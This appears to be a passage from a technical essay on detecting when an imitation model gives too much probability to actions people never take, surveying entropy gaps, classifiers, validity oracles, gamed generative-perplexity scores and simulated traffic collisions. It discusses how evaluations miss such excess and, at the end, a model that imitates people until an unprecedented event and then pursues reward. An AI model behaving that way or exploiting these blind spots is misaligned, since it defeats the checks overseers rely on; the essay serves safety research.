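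For a language model's next word, with 50,000 possible words and a tolerance of 0.00001, that comes to roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ human continuations of a single text. Gilbert and McMillan show that the strict version can be tested if the tester has a full description of the program, even an untrusted one. The number of samples needed then grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability, so the description doesn't help if some output has probability zero. In any case, nobody has such a description of human behaviour.

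The difficulty remains even when M is known exactly. Suppose M spreads its probability evenly over 10²⁰ answers. People might give all of these answers equally often, or they might give only half of them equally often, with no pattern to which half. In the second case, half of M's probability is excess. In both cases, a billion recorded human answers will almost certainly all be different, and M's log loss will be 46.05 nats on each. The two possible distributions of human answers differ in entropy by 0.69 nats, but a record without repeats gives no way to tell which one is real.

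Real behaviour has more structure than this, and a method that assumes some structure can do better. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) estimates the ratio between two distributions from samples of both and uses it to calculate any f-divergence. Its proof that the estimates converge assumes the difference between the distributions is smooth in a certain sense. For the smooth divergences, the proof also assumes the ratio stays between two fixed positive numbers, which rules out actions that only the model takes.

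One experiment by Ribero and colleagues closely resembles the search for excess mass. They compared 1,000 samples from an exponential energy spectrum with 1,000 from the same spectrum plus a narrow bump containing 1 to 5 per cent of the total. A test related to chi-squared detected the bump more often as it grew, up to 96 per cent of the time. The hockey-stick test did worse, and they don't recommend it as a general test for differences.

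They used it to audit six faulty privacy programs, with 5,000 samples from each distribution and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It caught three of the programs at least 99 per cent of the time and the others only 9 to 18 per cent. An earlier method needed millions of samples to find violations in one of the difficult cases. The results are encouraging for large differences between simple outputs, but an excess probability of 0.001 would account for only about five of the 5,000 samples.

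### Why the coverage profile measures the opposite error

The coverage profile is the share of human demonstrations that M underestimates by a factor of N or more. Because it averages over P, it gives no weight to actions that people never take, so it can't detect when M overestimates them.

The coverage profile works well for its intended purpose, predicting whether repeated sampling will succeed. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, forward KL improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse, and the profile was the better predictor for large N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the hockey-stick divergence in the same direction, measuring how much of a target distribution exceeds a given multiple of the base distribution. Sampling from the base would tend to miss this excess.

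A quantilizer needs the reverse of the coverage profile, the probability that a sample from M is an action that M overestimates by a factor of N or more. The hockey-stick divergence with λ = N can never exceed this probability. Exchanging P and M in Chen's inequality also gives an upper limit on it, namely

KL(M||P) / (ln N − 1).

For the 10,000-fold overestimate in the table, reverse KL is 0.000082 and the limit is 0.00001, the probability M gave to the action. A developer who knew the reverse KL would therefore find it very useful, even though it penalizes a single overestimate lightly.

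Another drawback of both versions of the profile is that they jump when a ratio reaches N. Aiyer and colleagues use this jump to prove that finite samples cannot evaluate the original version. Suppose N is 10 and people take an action 99 per cent of the time, while M gives it a probability of 0.099. The ratio is exactly 10, so the profile is 0.99. If people took the action 98.9999 per cent of the time, the ratio would be just under 10 and the profile would be zero. Telling these rates apart would take tens of billions of demonstrations. The problem disappears if no ratio is close to N and every human action has a known minimum probability. The hockey-stick divergence has no such jump, because an action just over the threshold adds almost nothing to it.

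### Replacing P with a stand-in

Computing reverse KL requires the value of P at the model's own samples, so some researchers substitute another model for P. The best-known example is generative perplexity, a standard measure for diffusion language models, which generate a passage by refining all of it in steps. Developers usually can't compute the probability these models assign to a given text, so they can't use ordinary held-out loss. Instead, they generate text and measure how predictable it is under a fixed language model R, typically GPT-2 large.

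Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what this measures. The average log loss of R on M's samples is

entropy of M + KL(M||R).

The second term is reverse KL with R in place of P, but the first is the entropy, or variety, of M's output. The entropy term in held-out loss depends only on the human data and is the same for every model, whereas here a model can get a lower score by being repetitive. The best possible score goes to a model that always produces the passage to which R assigns the highest probability.

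To show that this matters in practice, they built four text generators that involve no training. One repeatedly outputs the 400 most common tokens in order.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M, a diffusion model | 19.3 | 0.307 |
| Recital of 400 common tokens | 19.6 | 0.004 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 0.896 |
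| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 0.925 |

The recital scores better than every trained model in the comparison except CoBit-M. Developers often report the variety of words within each sample as a safeguard, but the recital also passes that check because it has more variety than real text. On a collection of shorter texts, a 64-token recital had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

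A developer of an ordinary language model can correct for the repetition, because averaging the model's own log loss over its samples estimates its entropy. Subtracting that entropy from the samples' average log loss under R leaves an estimate of KL(M||R). But R isn't P, so this estimate can miss M's overestimates. Suppose M gives posting card numbers a probability of 0.001, and R gives it 0.00001. The action adds only about 0.005 nats, although the true reverse KL is infinite because the clerk would never do it. If R was also trained with log loss on similar data and gives the action 0.001 too, the action adds nothing.

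Franca and Tong also propose a comparison that needs no language model. They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits each needs to encode the other's text. The two counts serve as proxies for the two directions of KL divergence. All four artificial generators scored worse than every trained model, but one that writes random common words and then repeats them came close, scoring 0.479 against 0.456 for CoBit-M. The compression programs use only local context, and each generator supplied only 1,024 samples, so an excess probability of 0.001 would affect about one sample.

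An older example from driving shows when a stand-in can help. Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018), in *R2P2*, trained models to forecast a car's path over the next few seconds. Since log loss barely penalizes a model for predicting paths through obstacles, they minimized

log loss of M on real paths + β × log loss of a stand-in on M's paths.

The first term prevents the collapse that generative perplexity rewards. The second uses a small network as a stand-in for the true distribution, trained to give each location around the car a probability from laser scans of the surroundings. The network is deliberately simple because, if gaps in the data led it to give some region far too little probability, it would wrongly penalize good forecasts there.

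On their own driving data, setting β to 0.1 lowered the best model's held-out log-likelihood from 70.2 to 66.9 nats, but raised the average log probability that the stand-in gave the model's forecasts from −125 to −119. A developer who chose by held-out likelihood would have rejected the change. The higher score from the stand-in is weak evidence of improvement, since the model was trained against that same stand-in. The example forecasts are more convincing, because some paths ran into obvious obstacles without the second term, and many of them avoided those obstacles with it. *Generative Hybrid Representations for Activity Forecasting with No-Regret Learning* (2019) used the same two-way objective to forecast people's movements and actions, again with an approximation in place of P.

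The method worked for driving because obstacles show up in a laser scan and drivers avoid them nearly everywhere, so the stand-in could learn to recognize implausible paths even in places it had never seen. Rhinehart and colleagues also suggest a stand-in that spreads its probability evenly over all obstacle-free space. This amounts to naming a set of forbidden actions before anyone looks at the model's output.

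## What can be learned by sampling from the model?

Sampling from the model can reveal the excess, which never appears in held-out demonstrations because those come from people. If M has an excess of ε, about one sample in 1/ε is an action no person would take, and 3/ε samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one such action. For ε = 0.001 that is 3,000 samples, which cost far less than 3,000 human demonstrations. But a person or program has to recognize any strange sample among the 3,000.

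### Log loss on the model's own samples

Log loss itself offers a way to look. Suppose again that M = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R produces only things people never do. Let L_P be M's average log loss on human actions and L_R its average log loss on actions drawn from R. A sample from M comes from R with probability ε and otherwise from P, so M's average log loss on its own samples is

(1 − ε) × L_P + ε × L_R.

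This is the entropy of M. Subtracting the held-out loss, L_P, leaves the entropy gap:

entropy gap = ε × (L_R − L_P).

If human answers cost 200 nats on average, excess answers cost 500, and ε is 0.001, the gap is 0.3 nats. That is 300 times the 0.001 nats by which the same excess raises held-out loss. The developer can also measure both averages directly, so the unknown entropy of P no longer matters. (Generative perplexity is a similar calculation in which a different, fixed model scores the samples.)

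If log loss has a standard deviation of 20 nats from answer to answer, the developer needs about 40,000 samples and as many held-out answers for a gap of 0.3 nats to reach two standard errors. In this example, the developer could more quickly draw 3,000 samples and read the few with the highest log loss, because a loss of 500 nats is 15 standard deviations above the human average.

The method works here only because each excess answer is so improbable. If R spreads its probability evenly over K answers, each has a log loss of ln(K/ε), and a loss of 500 nats requires about 10²¹⁴ different answers. If M instead puts the whole 0.001 on an empty answer, that answer has a log loss of only 6.9 nats, and the gap is 0.001 × (6.9 − 200), or −0.19 nats. A fluent answer of ordinary length that includes a customer's card number might have a log loss of 200 nats, the same as an ordinary answer, in which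 case there would be no gap.

Ordinary errors also produce gaps. The first flawed model of the shop clerk, which gives refusals too much probability, has an entropy of 0.950 nats and a held-out loss of 0.840 nats, so its gap is 0.110 nats without any excess. A model that gave refunds a probability of 0.75 and refusals 0.05 would err in the other direction, with a gap of −0.135 nats. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the model is accurate, or that overconfidence and excess cancel out.

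### Entropy drift in long texts

In real language models the gap is large. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares four models' perplexity on human text with their perplexity on the long texts each model generated. The last column converts the difference to nats.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity of generated text | Gap, nats per word |
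|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| An early Transformer | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

The entropy of each new word started near the held-out loss and rose as the text grew longer. If GPT-2's output were a mixture of ordinary text and uniformly random words, about an eighth of the words would have to be random to produce the gap between its entropy and the held-out loss. If the nonsense were less random, it would have to make up more of the text.

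Braverman and colleagues show how bad a model's samples can be despite a good held-out score. In their example, the model's text matches human writing, except that at each word it has a 1/T chance of switching permanently to random words, where T is the length of the text. For a text of 1,000 words, this chance of switching adds only 0.001 nats per word to the held-out loss. Yet 63 per cent of the texts the model generates switch at some point, and on average 37 per cent of all the words are random.

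They also prove that a simple correction, which raises the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescales, closes the gap and lowers held-out loss. The guaranteed improvement is small, about 0.004 nats per word for a gap as large as GPT-2's, so a developer watching held-out loss might hardly notice it.

Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, restate a bound by Braverman and colleagues as a total over the whole text. Let η be a limit on the model's divergence from people in nats per word, V the size of the vocabulary and T again the number of words. After we mix in a share η of uniformly random text, to keep every probability above zero, the entropy gap is at most

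√(2η(T + 1)) × (T ln V + ln(1/η)).

For 1,000 words, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a divergence of a millionth of a nat per word, the bound allows a gap of 485 nats. This is loose for the error we care about, since the exact formula allows at most about 11 nats when the only fault is an excess of 0.001. At a divergence of a thousandth of a nat per word, the bound is about 15,300 nats, which is more than the entropy of completely random text, so it rules nothing out. A good held-out score therefore can't replace measuring the gap.

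*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* measured it in 19 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. It was given the first 128 tokens of human text, plus the original prompt for the stories and programs. For each model and type of text, the researchers took 5,000 examples of up to 1,024 tokens and subtracted the average log loss on the human continuations from the average entropy of the generated ones.

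The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of generated text rose. The gap between the two shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model a hundred times larger would have a gap about 20 per cent smaller on prose and 75 per cent smaller on code.

The paper explains this with a simplified model that derails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. Turing's estimate again gives the probability of this. If the frequency of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, that probability is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 1/α − 1. The researchers measured α at 0.92 and 1.11 for the two kinds of prose, which predicts almost no improvement with more training data, and at 1.5 for code, which predicts an exponent of −0.33. The match is encouraging,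 but it rests on three datasets, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The averages also don't show whether a few samples turned into complete nonsense or all of them became slightly too varied. Only the first would be excess in our sense, and the distribution of losses across samples could distinguish the two.

Developers can easily remove the gap without removing the excess. In the same experiments, lowering the temperature reduced entropy and raised log loss, and at some setting the two were equal. Instruction tuning had a similar effect, and left the largest models with too little entropy. Truncation sampling also lowers entropy and raises log loss. Ahmed and Singh's method adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how unpredictable the following words would be. They prove that the best setting makes the average of this unpredictability match human text without raising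 log loss. But after any of these corrections, a small gap is weak evidence that the excess is gone, because the correction was designed to produce a small gap or tends to produce one anyway.

### Training a classifier to tell samples from people

A developer can also collect equal numbers of human actions and model samples and train a classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier attributes an action to the model whenever M(x) is greater than P(x), and its accuracy is

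(1 + total variation distance) / 2.

If an excess of 0.001 is M's only error, M gives every human action slightly less probability than people do. The best classifier therefore attributes every human action to people and only the excess to the model. It is right about every human action and about one model sample in a thousand, so its accuracy is 50.05 per cent. It would take four million test examples for that accuracy to differ from guessing by two standard errors.

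The individual scores are much more informative than the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gives the probability s that an action came from the model, then s/(1 − s) estimates M(x)/P(x), the ratio a quantilizer needs to limit. A perfect classifier would give every excess action a score of 1 and everything else a score just below a half. The developer could read the top-scoring samples and define a named set by what they have in common. In 10,000 fresh samples from the model and 10,000 fresh human actions, we would expect ten actions in the set from the model and none from people. If both produced such actions equally often, the chance that all ten came from the model would be about 1 in 1,000. The data have to be fresh because a flexible classifier can find some feature in any finite collection that happens to occur only in the model's half.

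So a classifier can, in principle, identify a set of overproduced outputs that nobody thought to look for. Learning such a set is harder than testing one already chosen, because the classifier might see only ten excess samples among 20,000 training examples, and ordinary errors will usually provide a much stronger signal. The flawed clerk model has a total variation distance of 0.1, which allows up to 55 per cent accuracy, and the gain over chance comes entirely from harmless differences in how often the clerk gives refunds. A classifier trained on a language model's output might use its capacity to detect favourite phrases and sentence lengths. It may also miss differences in content, as Taylor and colleagues warned about a distinguisher that detects only grammatical differences.

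Ranking the samples by profit first would help the classifier distinguish them from human trades. The stock-trading model overestimates the probability of breaking into the exchange by 0.001, and break-ins make up a tenth of the most profitable 1 per cent of its samples. If the classifier compares only that 1 per cent with human trades above the same profit, the total variation distance rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the best accuracy from 50.05 to 55 per cent. This requires more human data, since collecting 1,000 human trades in that range takes about 111,000 trades in all.

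Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) argue in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* that a model trained adversarially against such a classifier still has the same limits as any model trained without information about which outputs are invalid.

### Asking whether an output is valid

Hanneke and colleagues supply that information through an oracle, a person or program that can check whether any single output is clearly invalid. Their example is a LaTeX compiler, which rejects a formula with mismatched braces. They assume that real data are always valid, but the oracle may also accept things that never occur in real data.

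The developer can then check a finished model simply by having the oracle label 3/ε samples from it. If the oracle accepts them all, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that less than ε of the model's probability is on invalid outputs. The number of labels needed equals the number of demonstrations needed to test a named set. If the oracle recognizes card numbers, this check can show that M's probability of posting one is low enough, which a human record without cases cannot show.

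The developer can avoid most of the labelling by checking the quantilizer's output instead of checking M directly. With q = 0.001 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, checking M directly means showing that ε is below 0.00001, which takes 300,000 labels. To check the quantilizer's output, the developer could draw 300,000 samples from M, rank them by proxy utility and ask the oracle about only the top 300. If none is invalid, the quantilizer's share of invalid outputs is probably below 1 per cent. This result holds only for that proxy utility and those situations, because a different ranking would select other samples.

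Training a model to avoid invalid outputs takes many more queries. Hanneke and colleagues seek a model that rarely produces invalid outputs and whose loss is close to that of the best fully valid model in some family. They cap the loss, so a model may give zero probability to a few human actions if this avoids many invalid outputs. A quantilizer's operators should usually accept this tradeoff. Uncapped log loss rules it out, because the loss is infinite if any observed action has zero probability. For example, suppose the real data form an irregular patch on a plane and the candidate models are uniform distributions over rectangles. Maximum likelihood then selects a rectangle that covers all the data, even if most of its area is invalid.

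If the learner must choose a member of the original family, the number of queries can grow exponentially. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with a family in which each model outputs 0 half the time and its own number i the other half. People always output 0, and only one other number is valid. The learner has to search for that number to find the valid model, and human data don't help because they contain only 0s. A model that always outputs 0 isn't in the family, but it is valid, fits the data better and requires no search.

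Their algorithm makes use of this freedom. In each round, it fits the best model that gives zero probability to every output known to be invalid, draws samples from it and asks the oracle about them. If all are valid, it stops. Otherwise it adds the invalid ones to its list and fits again. If it runs out of rounds, it picks one of the fitted models at random and keeps only outputs that at least one later model could also have produced, replacing the rest with a known valid output. The number of queries grows in proportion to

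(loss cap)² × ln(number of candidates) / (loss tolerance² × allowed invalid share).

For a million candidates, a cap of 10 nats, a loss tolerance of 0.1 nats and an invalid share of 0.001, this is about 140 million queries, ignoring constant factors, which is feasible for a compiler but not for people.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, find two situations in which fewer queries are enough. One is realizability, where the true distribution is itself among the candidates. Choosing the candidate with the lowest log loss then needs no queries, and the number of demonstrations grows only as the inverse of the allowed invalid share, because a candidate with an excess of ε has a log loss at least about ε nats per demonstration higher than the true distribution's. They also show that a learner that must choose one of the candidates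 can't improve on this dependence in general. The result supports ordinary training with log loss, but only under realizability, which also limited the guarantees for behaviour cloning.

In the other situation, a fairly simple rule separates valid from invalid outputs. The learner fits a model as usual, labels some of its samples, learns the rule from these labeled samples and human data, and removes the outputs that the rule rejects. If the rule comes from a class with a VC dimension of 10 and at least a fixed fraction of the fitted model's outputs are valid, reaching an invalid share of 0.001 takes about 69,000 labels, again ignoring constants.

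All of this depends on the oracle judging outputs correctly, which is often hard. Hanneke and colleagues quote machine-written Wikipedia markup with links to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians", and they had to check whether such pages existed. They also imagine a model trained on mathematics papers that copies their style without producing valid proofs. If three of 3,000 samples are invalid, a labeller who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid outputs would reject about 30 valid ones, so someone would need to check the rejects again. Invalid outputs that the labeller accepts are a worse problem, because nobody checks them again.

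The assumption that real data are always valid fails for misconduct that people do commit, such as rigging the market. Hanneke and colleagues suggest removing invalid examples from the training data. A quantilizer's operators might well prefer a base distribution cleaned this way. But to find out whether M overestimates how often traders rig the market, they also need to know how often human traders do it.

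### Collisions in simulated traffic

Both rates can be measured in driving research. Companies test self-driving cars in simulators that imitate other road users, and programs can check whether a simulated car hits something or leaves the road. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a competition in which entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and submit 32 simulated versions of the next eight seconds.

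The challenge scores collisions by likelihood rather than simply counting them. For each feature of the traffic, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 simulations and uses it to find the likelihood of what really happened. Waymo's official page, *Sim Agents*, lists yes-or-no features for collisions, leaving the road and, since the 2025 version, running a red light. The final score is a weighted average, in which collisions have a weight of 0.25 according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

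This is a held-out likelihood on a named set, estimated from the model's samples. If nobody crashed in the recording and a simulated car crashes in one of 32 simulations, its likelihood for the collision feature is roughly 31/32. An excess of 0.001 on collisions therefore lowers the final score by only about 0.00025. The test set has 44,920 scenarios, so an entry contains about 1.4 million simulations, and Waymo could easily measure such an excess even though it has little effect on the final score.

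Montali and colleagues had good reason not to use the collision rate alone, since a simulator can reduce it to zero by keeping every car still. They also point out that real drivers sometimes crash, so a simulator that never produces crashes cuts off the tail of the human distribution. Another benchmark, nuPlan, relies mostly on thresholds and safety checks, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers Waymo's scoring because it measures how humanlike the driving is. The safety checks are closer to what a quantilizer's base distribution needs, since too few crashes would do no harm there.

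In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) counted the events for all moving road users in recordings and in simulations. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded driving by next-token prediction, and CAT-K is a similar model trained further on its own simulations.

| | Recorded traffic | SMART | CAT-K |
|---|---|---|---|
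| Road users that collide | 0.56% | 3.13% | 3.41% |
| Road users that leave the road | 1.59% | 2.52% | 2.54% |
| Scenes with a traffic violation | 20.7% | 38.8% | 36.5% |

Both imitators overestimate collisions about sixfold. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chose among SMART's simulated drivers by a measure on which crashes happened to score best, it could crash 31 per cent of the time, compared with at most 5.6 per cent if it sampled from the recorded drivers.

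The true factor may be larger, because many recorded collisions and road departures are probably labelling errors, according to *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025). *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that the human rates are near zero. The errors also distort the challenge's score. The first paper cites an earlier analysis, which found that a simulator identical to human drivers, but without collisions or road departures, would score 0.72, while one that also reproduced the recorded collisions would score 0.82.

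Wang and colleagues suggest a cause of strange simulated driving that held-out recordings would not reveal. The recording car can't see everything, so a driver who brakes for an obstacle hidden from it seems to stop for no reason, and a model trained on the recordings learns to stop for no reason. Held-out recordings have the same blind spots, so learning this habit improves the model's log loss on them. To correct it, they simulated many futures, labelled the failures with automatic rules and trained an evaluator to steer the simulator away from them. CAT-K's collision rate fell from 3.41 to 2.46 per cent, but its score in the Waymo challenge worsened from 0.765 to 0.719.

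They attribute the lower score to a trade-off between matching the recordings and driving sensibly, which is probably only part of the explanation. The score for speeds and accelerations fell by a quarter, and the error of the simulation closest to the recording rose from 1.99 to 3.34 even though the average error fell. This suggests that the corrected simulator produces a narrower range of driving, which makes it less realistic, but not in a way that is dangerous for a quantilizer.

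### Which excess each test would miss

How well the tests work depends on the kind of excess. The table compares four kinds in a language model, assuming that people never produce them in the situation tested.

| Excess | Entropy gap | Classifier | Validity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strings of random words | Positive and large | Easy to learn | Easy to label |
| Silence | Negative | Easy to learn | Found only if the labeller counts silence as invalid |
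| Fluent answer with a real card number | Near zero | Learnable if the classifier can tell real numbers from invented ones | Found if the labeller can check the number |
| Polished proof with a subtle error | Near zero | Hard to learn | Needs an expert or a proof checker |

The entropy gap is the easiest to compute and requires human data and the model's probabilities. It works best on garbled output, which most proxy utilities would rank low anyway. The classifier needs human data but not the probabilities, and it is the only one of the three that might flag silence before anyone thought to check for it. Automatic traffic checks behave like validity labels and miss odd driving that breaks none of their rules.

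Validity labels need no human demonstrations, so a developer can use them in the unfamiliar situations where a Bayesian imitator is most likely to act differently from people. But the developer still has to think of those situations. If a model imitates people until some unprecedented event happens and pursues reward afterwards, every sample will look normal until a test includes that event.
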